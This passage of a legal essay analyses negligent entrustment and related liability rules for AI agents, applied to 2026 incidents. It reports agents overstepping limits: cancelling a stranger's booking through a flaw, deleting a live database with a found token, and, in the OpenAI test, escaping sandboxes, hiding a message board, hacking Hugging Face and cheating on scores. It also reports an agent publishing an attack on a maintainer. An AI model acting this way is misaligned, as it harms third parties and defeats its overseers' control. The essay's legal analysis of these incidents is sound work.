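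Georgia's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Quynn v. Hulsey* (2020), where a company truck had killed a pedestrian. The company admitted vicarious liability, so the trial judge dismissed the claims that it had itself been negligent. The jury then blamed the driver and the pedestrian equally. Georgia bars claimants who are 50% at fault, so the pedestrian's side recovered nothing. The claim would have survived if a jury had shifted even one percentage point of fault from the pedestrian to the company. The Supreme Court held that the state's fault-sharing statute had displaced the rule that such an admission ends claims over the company's own negligence, because juries must consider everyone who contributed to the harm.

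The importer can use the admission rule if his clerk carelessly ordered the deletion. If he admits responsibility for the clerk, the jury may never hear that he gave the clerk, who was untrained, the power to delete records. If the agent acted alone, there is no employee whose wrong he can admit responsibility for.

A court that adopted Lior's proposal would change that. In a state like California, the importer could admit vicarious liability for the agent and then argue that the agent's earlier deletion was irrelevant. The supplier would no longer have to prove what the importer knew, but it would still have to prove that the latest deletion was wrongful, possibly without its best evidence. A claimant seeking punitive damages should also check whether the state makes an exception for them, as California does.

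### Treating the agent as an animal

English law has a rule for people who keep dangerous animals, which can't themselves be sued. Under the Animals Act 1971, an animal's keeper is generally anyone who owns or possesses it. If the animal escapes, that person remains its keeper until someone else becomes its keeper.

The Act is strictest about dangerous species, which people don't commonly domesticate in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. The keeper must pay even if the animal had always behaved well. Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* gives the example of a zoo visitor injured by an escaped lion. The older common law was equally strict. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a judge held a circus liable for injuries caused by a trained elephant, although he accepted that it was no more dangerous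 than a cow.

For other animals, such as dogs, the claimant must prove three things under section 2(2):

1. The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. That likelihood came from a characteristic that its species doesn't normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew about the characteristic.

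One judge called this subsection "oracular and opaque" and another called its drafting "grotesque", according to Deka Chambers (2021).

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook proposes adapting the Act so that the user of an AI agent counts as its keeper. The user would be strictly liable if he knew the agent was dangerous, for instance because it had known criminal tendencies or no safeguards. Krook describes this as the Act's rule for dangerous species, but that rule doesn't require knowledge. His proposal is closer to the rule for dogs, and a deployer who had learned nothing about his agent would not be liable under it.

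If a model's known tendency comes from its weights, every copy has it, so it resembles a lion's nature. If it comes from the importer's instructions, tools or stored notes, it is more like a bad temper that one dog has learned. AI agents as a whole don't fit the dangerous-species rule well, since most draft emails and book meetings without hurting anybody. A model built to attack computer networks fits it better.

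The dog rule could have the odd effect of weakening a claim when every copy of an agent shares the fault. The Act defines "species" to include a variety, and in *Hunt v Wallis* (1994) a judge compared a border collie with other border collies, not with dogs in general. If a court compared the importer's agent only with copies of the same model, a tendency to delete records would be normal for its kind, which would weaken the supplier's claim.

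The words "in particular circumstances" provide a way around this. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), frightened horses broke out of their field and one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers liable, although bolting is normal for a badly frightened horse. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that evades restrictions only when something blocks its task, provided the importer knew about the tendency.

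American law has a similar rule. Section 23 of the Third Restatement covers animals whose owner knows or has reason to know that they have dangerous tendencies "abnormal for the animal's category". It therefore raises the same question about which category to use. The rule applies only to physical harm.

Lior rejects the animal comparison because nobody can reliably sort AI systems into wild and domesticated, and because people build AI for their own purposes, while animals have needs of their own. The second point distinguishes an agent from a dog but gives little reason to treat the agent's keeper more leniently. The comparison's main attraction is that a dog's keeper can be liable without any showing that the dog was negligent. If a legislature adapted that rule for AI, a claim against the supplier would not require proof of an underlying wrong.

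### Product claims against the developer

American product liability covers businesses that sell or distribute a defective product. The defect may be in how a particular item was made, in its design or in its warnings. If a court accepts that an agent is a product, a developer that sells one with no way to block deletions might be liable for its design. The importer bought the agent and used it, so he is outside the chain of sale. That would change if he repackaged it and sold it to other firms.

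These claims have gaps even against developers. Ramakrishnan points out that they don't cover a model that a developer runs only internally, because nobody has sold or distributed it. He also thinks the usual jury instructions can mislead, because the jury must consider whether a safer design was available, even though the complaint may be that the developer tested too little or failed to monitor its customers. Lior adds that a manufacturer can often satisfy its duty to warn just by giving a long list of possible risks.

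The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against developers easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the old rules continue to cover earlier ones. The main changes for AI are these:

- Software counts as a product, including AI that a customer uses over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier provides it outside a commercial activity.
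- A manufacturer can be liable for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
- Compensation can cover destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner used the data for professional purposes.
- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

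If a defective agent wipes a family's photographs, the family may be able to claim the cost of restoring them. The supplier would get nothing for the lost order records, because the directive compensates only natural persons and the records were business data. The directive also doesn't make most deployers liable. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. Retraining a model might count as a substantial modification, but writing a one-line goal probably would not.

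### When entrustment adds something

If the importer's agent deleted the records by itself, an entrustment claim adds little to an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't require an entrustee. Entrustment adds more when a human received the dangerous thing and somebody had reason not to trust that human with it.

- **The user isn't an employee.** A gym lets a freelance marketer use an agent connected to its members' records, although it knows he used another client's agent to harass people. If he does it again, the gym usually isn't vicariously liable for a freelancer, but it chose to give him access.
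- **An employee uses the agent for private ends.** The importer knows that his clerk has used the agent to spy on a former girlfriend and leaves his access in place. The next time is probably outside the clerk's job, so *respondeat superior* may fail.
- **The product works, but the customer is dangerous.** Ramakrishnan describes a developer that gives a powerful unreleased model to someone who plainly lacks the competence or inclination to use it safely. If no redesign could have prevented the misuse, a defect claim is difficult. The developer's mistake was its choice of customer, as it was for the car dealer in Vermont. Ramakrishnan would use ordinary negligence here, but this is also a standard entrustment case.
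- **Someone lends a login to a person who runs an unsafe agent.** A shop owner gives her bank login to a bookkeeper who, she knows, lets an unsupervised agent make payments and has already sent one client's money to the wrong account. She didn't deploy the agent, and the bookkeeper is a person, so the objection about software doesn't arise.

Entrustment can also be worth adding when another claim already covers the harm. In Georgia, it lets the jury assign fault to the employer who handed over the access as well as to the employee who misused it, which can matter a lot to a claimant whose own share of the fault is close to 50%.

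## Applying the test to recorded incidents

The importer's case is invented, so nobody disputes its facts. This section applies the same steps to four incidents from 2026 whose facts are incomplete. No court appears to have ruled on an entrustment claim over any of them, so the results are arguments about what a claimant could prove. The analysis mostly uses American rules, although one incident happened in Australia, where a court would apply Australian law.

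### The gym waitlist

An Australian man whom the press calls Andrew used an AI agent to book popular classes at his gym. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, he ran the agent on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an AI model to messaging apps, websites and other tools. The agent found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed.

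Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the first person's spot, "and it actually went through", so Andrew was now third.

Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back, but it couldn't. The system did check identity when someone made a booking or joined a waitlist, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the back. Andrew then had the agent email the software provider about the flaw, but nobody appears to have told the stranger.

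This story warrants caution. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which led to considerable public scepticism, according to Information Age. He has since taken down his blog post about the incident. The order of events is also unclear. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report in which Andrew asks about the waitlist and the agent then tells him about the cancellation. The Next Web says the agent had cancelled the booking before he asked.

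Andrew both deployed and used the agent, so he could not have lent it to anyone else. An entrustment claim would have to argue that he entrusted his gym account to the agent, as an owner entrusts a car to a driver. That claim would fail if the flaw let anyone cancel bookings without logging in, because the agent could then have cancelled them without his account.

The best evidence of what Andrew knew is the agent's message about booking too far ahead. If he read it before asking about the waitlist, he knew that this agent would use a flaw in this gym's system to get him a place. That might satisfy even Georgia's actual-knowledge test. He then asked whether the agent could move him past three people. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted by The Next Web, points out that the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. Andrew's question wasn't an order, but he had reason to expect that the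 agent would try.

If the agent cancelled the booking before he had read anything of the kind, the claimant can rely only on general warnings. In February, The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reported a warning about OpenClaw's combination of access to private data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted material. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, admitted that the tool was "simply not done yet". But those warnings were mainly about data theft, which is a different harm from pushing people out of a queue.

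Andrew would have a weaker defense than Alice, the hypothetical user whose agent hacked a cloud service to book a class. Alice had told her agent to ask before doing anything sensitive, and nothing in the accounts of Andrew's case suggests that he did. He was also head of AI at a technology company, according to Men's Fitness. A court would therefore consider his special knowledge, and he would not qualify for the protection Pearson proposes for ordinary users.

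The choice of model matters too. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, though Steinberger told Information Age that nobody had specified the version. Steinberger also said that the newest models from the leading developers usually refuse to behave this way. If Andrew chose an older model to save money, a claimant could compare that to carelessly choosing a driver.

Andrew could have asked the agent to propose bookings and made them himself, but that would have left him with much of the chore he wanted to avoid. Requiring approval only for anything that affected another customer would have taken him very little effort. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, recommends human approval particularly where an agent may interact with other users (ASD, 2026). It gave that advice the day after the story broke, so the advice is weak evidence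 of what Andrew should have done earlier. However, ASD's earlier guidance had warned that agents may exploit loopholes.

The underlying wrong is clear, because a person who deliberately cancelled a stranger's booking would have wronged them. The flaw in the gym's software wouldn't excuse Andrew, since it was there before the agent acted and the agent exploited it, but it might make the software company share the blame. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, says those who could be liable include the operator of the vulnerable system, the user, the designer of the agent software and the developer of the model.

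The claim would probably fail because the stranger suffered no injury or property damage, only the loss of a place in a queue and perhaps a missed class. Even if a court allowed a claim for purely financial loss, it would be for the price of a gym class. Under Ohio's bill, with its "direct or indirect harm", there would be no need to argue about what Andrew knew, but the loss would still be too small to sue over.

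The result therefore depends most on what the stranger lost. If the queue had been for a hospital scan, the same cancellation might have delayed a diagnosis and caused a serious injury. The lawyers would then have good reason to dispute exactly when Andrew read each message.

Delaney says liability in Australia would depend on what the user authorised, what risks he could reasonably anticipate, and whether he was acting in trade or commerce. Mallesons, an Australian law firm, expects organisations to be liable in many cases for what their agents do. Andrew was acting for himself, so consumer law aimed at businesses would probably not apply to him.

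### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, according to Brinsa, its coding agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the company's system for trying out changes. The agent was made by Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. While looking for a way around a credential problem, it found a token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file.

The agent used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were stored where the same deletion erased them too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the cloud platform didn't require confirmation. The agent then wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken. The confession is useful evidence that PocketOS had given the agent rules, but much weaker evidence of why the agent broke them, since a model can write a convincing explanation without reliable access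 to the cause.

Brinsa doesn't report who left the token in the file, whether anyone at PocketOS knew it could delete live data, or what the company's customers lost.

PocketOS can't bring an entrustment claim for the loss of its own database, because it did the entrusting. It could seek compensation from Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider instead. Its strongest claim may be against the provider, whose platform let anyone holding a single token delete a whole volume in one step. The provider would reply that PocketOS left the token unsecured and stored its backups alongside the data. A jury could reduce any award for that, and the provider's standard terms might already exclude most of its liability.

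Suppose a rental firm that used PocketOS couldn't see its bookings for two days and turned drivers away. If it sued PocketOS for negligent entrustment, the agent would correspond to the driver and the token to the car. But PocketOS never deliberately gave the agent the token. Brinsa argues that the agent "never exceeded the access it had been handed". By that reasoning, everything the agent could reach had been handed to it. This is a sensible rule for engineers, but a court might require more, such as proof that PocketOS knew the token was there.

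PocketOS would cite its safety rules as proof that it hadn't allowed the deletion. But if those rules covered destructive commands, they would also show that PocketOS had foreseen this kind of harm. It would then have to explain why it relied on the agent to obey them when it could have removed the token.

The customers would find it harder to prove that PocketOS knew this agent was unfit. Nothing in Brinsa's account shows that the agent had misused a credential before. The gym incident may have involved the same model, but the press didn't report it until August, so PocketOS probably hadn't heard of it in April. The result would change most if a log entry showed that the agent had picked up a stray credential before and that somebody at PocketOS had seen it.

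Without such an entry, the rental firm would do better to plead ordinary negligence, which doesn't require showing that the agent was unfit or that PocketOS had handed it anything. Keeping a separate backup would have been sensible even if PocketOS had never used AI, because an employee can also delete a volume by mistake.

The loss happened in nine seconds, too fast for an alert or a stop button to help, so the lack of either didn't cause it. The argument about care is therefore limited to precautions taken beforehand, such as a token with fewer powers, backups kept elsewhere or a compulsory confirmation. PocketOS deserves some credit for putting the agent in a copy of its system, but the copy offered little protection because it contained a key to the original.

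If a court is willing to judge software by human standards, the underlying wrong is fairly easy to establish, because a human programmer who ignored written rules and deleted a client's data would have been careless. The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle, because the rental firm has a contract with PocketOS, and courts usually leave financial losses between contracting parties to their contract. A traveller who arrived to find no car would have no contract with PocketOS and would normally have to claim against the rental firm.

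Under an owner-liability rule, PocketOS would be the keeper, since it ran the agent for its own purposes. If the rule followed Florida's approach to permission, where consent to a drive covers wherever the driver goes, the customers wouldn't have to prove that PocketOS had handed over the token or known about a fault. They would still have to show that the rule covered lost data and that their contracts hadn't waived the claim.

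### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The models ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internal service connected to the internet. To measure the models' full ability to attack, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have.

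OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline, which is unusually helpful on the question of knowledge.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note in Artifactory for other agents | No response recorded |
| May 26 | One reached the internet through Artifactory | In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
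| June 26 | They obtained administrator access to Artifactory | No response recorded |
| July 4–8 | They overloaded Artifactory, then regained internet access and rebuilt their message board | It opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests |
| July 10–12 | They found working Hugging Face credentials online, ran commands on its servers and collected more credentials | No response recorded |
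| July 19–21 | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led it to begin stopping the tests, and it traced the intrusion and disclosed its role |

Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16, three days before OpenAI's alert. The attack may have involved 1,200 agents at its height, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), which draws on an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. According to OpenAI's July updates, they also used four accounts on other services, including one as a relay for the attack and another to store data.

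None of it improved their scores. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

The first legal response came from 15 state attorneys general, who asked OpenAI to preserve all documents about the intrusion and warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. In their letter, dated August 3 according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, they also sought any notes the agent had left for later versions of itself. They wanted OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the tests until it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, an order to supply information. LASST sued in September, and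 California sued in November.

To bring an entrustment claim, Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI handed a dangerous tool to someone else. That would be difficult because OpenAI trained the models, ran them and owned the network they started from. If the models are treated as the party entrusted with the tool, OpenAI lent its own computers to its own software. The models could instead be treated as the tool, entrusted to the employees who ran the test, but OpenAI is already vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness at work.

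The evidence of what OpenAI knew is much stronger. An internal team had seen agents on the internet about six weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. That may be true, but the team's knowledge would usually count as the company's. OpenAI could reply that the team saw different models, or saw too little to recognise the danger. That is why the team's messages from May would be important evidence.

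UK Human Rights Blog is less critical of OpenAI, suggesting that the company may not have been negligent if the flaw in its system wasn't reasonably evident. It compares the escape with *Rylands v Fletcher*, a Victorian case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine through old shafts. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though nobody had known that the shafts were connected to the mine. Under modern English law, the claimant would also have to show that harm of this type was foreseeable. The blog adds that the OpenAI incident may make later escapes easier to foresee.

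OpenAI's timeline makes the July attack look like one of those later escapes, because agents had already reached the internet in May. The mill owner is a better comparison for OpenAI before May 26 than in July, when it ran agents again after some of its staff had seen the earlier escape.

Restarting the tests after the repair was also a new handover. OpenAI had closed a known route to administrator access and removed the exposed credentials, which counts in its favour. But the repair didn't address the agents' unauthorised communication, because the people in charge hadn't recognised it. They had wiped the message board without knowing it existed, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

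A claimant could also criticise the design of the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or about 22%, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board during the attack. Limiting how long an agent could spend on an apparently impossible task might have removed much of the pressure to cheat. This argument relies partly on hindsight, since OpenAI established the pattern during its investigation. But a developer that tests agents for their ability to break into systems should expect some of them to try to break out of the test environment.

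The same point weakens a defence based on the attack's novelty. Abungu expects developers to argue that nobody could foresee a harm because it came about in a new or complex way. OpenAI could truthfully say that the agents used previously unknown flaws. But ExploitGym measures skill at exploiting flaws, so it wasn't extraordinary for an agent to find one.

If a human had done what the agents did, the underlying wrong would be easy to prove. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued towards the goal. From a person, that would be strong evidence of recklessness. Axios quotes Lior's view that a court can sometimes infer fault from conduct alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A break-in at another company seems at least as clear a sign that someone failed to control the agents.

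English lawyers have considered whether an AI's own act could break the chain of causation. Freshfields explains that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compared an outsider's misuse of AI to a criminal's use of a knife, for which the supplier usually isn't liable. An AI's autonomous act also resembles a human decision, but freeing the deployer from liability might leave nobody legally responsible. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce concluded that a developer or deployer could be liable for harm caused by an AI's autonomous act unless the harm was unforeseeable.

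The kind of loss Hugging Face suffered is the hardest part of an ordinary negligence claim. It had to investigate, replace credentials and repair its defences, and a court might treat all of that as purely financial loss. *Intel v. Hamidi* would also make it harder for Hugging Face to claim for trespass to its computers, because California requires damage or impaired performance. Running commands on dozens of servers seems more intrusive than sending the unwanted emails in that case, but Hugging Face would still need evidence of what the commands did to the servers. Proof that the agents had damaged or slowed them would probably help its claim more than further evidence about what OpenAI knew.

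English law might be more favourable to claimants on this point. UK Human Rights Blog suggests that a claim for trespass to goods is possible, and cites a 2026 decision against Saudi Arabia for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. That infection was deliberate, however, and the blog reports no known English case about an unintended intrusion of this kind.

Hugging Face may not want to sue in any case. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Public authorities don't need to show the same private loss, which may be one reason they have taken the lead. The owners of the four accounts might also have claims, though their losses were probably small.

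Under an owner-liability rule, OpenAI would be the owner or keeper on any definition, because it developed the agents, ran them and decided what they could use. Hugging Face would have a fairly simple claim if the rule covered the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it would recover nothing if the rule were limited to physical harm.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the software run faster. The task carried the label "Good first issue", which projects use for work that suits newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of "prejudice" and of hurting matplotlib.

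Willison thought the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account was running on OpenClaw. He inferred from the account's reply that the agent was acting with considerable autonomy. Shambaugh evidently agreed, since he wrote about the incident under the title "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me". But a reply in an agent's name doesn't prove that nobody asked for it. The person who ran the agent remains anonymous, and their instructions matter a great deal.

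If the operator told the agent to attack Shambaugh, or read the post and approved it, Shambaugh could sue the operator for ordinary defamation and wouldn't need to claim negligent entrustment. The operator would have published the post through a machine, as someone might with a scheduled email. If the operator told the agent only to contribute to open-source projects, the agent looks more like a driver who was lent a car, except that the operator handed over a GitHub account and a blog.

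Fitness and knowledge would then depend on the agent's past. An earlier hostile post that the operator had seen would be good evidence that the agent was unfit and that the operator knew it. Standing instructions to argue back when somebody rejected the agent's work would also be good evidence of both, because the operator would have helped to create the tendency. The published warnings about OpenClaw are less useful because the experts quoted by The Star in early February were worried about stolen data, and an operator could know about that risk without expecting an agent to insult people.

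The operator could easily have taken more care. An agent that writes code all day may publish a blog post only occasionally, and reading each post before it goes up would take a few minutes. Requiring approval only for anything about a named person would have taken even less time. A court might also question whether a coding agent needed a blog.

It is more doubtful that there was an underlying wrong. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and American courts usually treat an accusation of prejudice as opinion unless it implies facts that somebody could disprove. An unfair post can therefore do harm without being unlawful, and entrustment can't make the operator liable for a lawful post. If a human contributor could lawfully have published the same words, it would be strange to make the operator pay because software wrote them.

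If the post did contain a false statement of fact and Shambaugh counted as a public figure, he would normally have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. Software may not have knowledge in that sense, and the operator may never have seen the post. Gervais and Nay's proposed theory of attribution might supply the missing state of mind, but no court has to accept it. English rules on negligent misrepresentation would not help much either, because they generally protect people who relied on a false statement, not the person it was about.

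Before any of that, Shambaugh would have to find the operator. He could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub or the blog's host to reveal the account holder's details. American courts protect anonymous speech, so he would first have to show that his claim had some substance. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman wanted the identity of a blogger who had attacked his character. Delaware's Supreme Court refused to order disclosure because readers would not have taken the posts as statements of fact. Shambaugh's claim could fail for the same reason.

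An entrustment claim makes the search even harder. Shambaugh would need the agent's instructions and logs to show that the operator knew it was unfit, but he would have to identify the operator to get them. The Delaware court didn't require claimants to prove what only the anonymous defendant could know, and other courts might apply that exception here. Even then, he might find only a false name. He probably couldn't sue the host instead, because federal law generally protects websites from liability for what others post.

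His position would improve most if the post contained a false and damaging statement of fact. That would supply the underlying wrong and help him persuade a court to unmask the operator. He would then also have a conventional defamation claim, which would probably be stronger than the entrustment claim.

Owner liability would do little here. It would remove the need to prove what the operator knew, but Shambaugh would still need somebody to sue. It also raises a constitutional problem. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault for defamation, at least on matters of public concern. A legislature could make the operator pay for a deleted database without proof of carelessness, but probably not for a defamatory blog post.

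### Where each claim is most likely to fail

The weakest step in all of these entrustment claims is treating software as the recipient, because the Restatement refers to a person. The table assumes that a court has accepted an AI agent as an entrustee, to show the next weakest step.

| Claim | Step most likely to fail | Fact that would help most | Would owner liability help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gym member against Andrew | Kind of loss | Missing the place caused a serious injury | Barely, because the loss is tiny |
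| PocketOS for its own database | Roles, because it did the entrusting | None for entrustment; a known defect might support a claim against a supplier | No, because PocketOS is the owner |
| PocketOS's customers against PocketOS | Knowledge | Somebody had seen the agent use a stray credential before | Yes, if it covers data and their contracts allow the claim |
| Hugging Face against OpenAI | Kind of loss | The agents damaged or slowed its servers | Yes, if it covers the cost of responding to an intrusion |
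| Shambaugh against the anonymous operator | Underlying wrong, if he can find the operator | The post stated a damaging falsehood as fact | Probably not |
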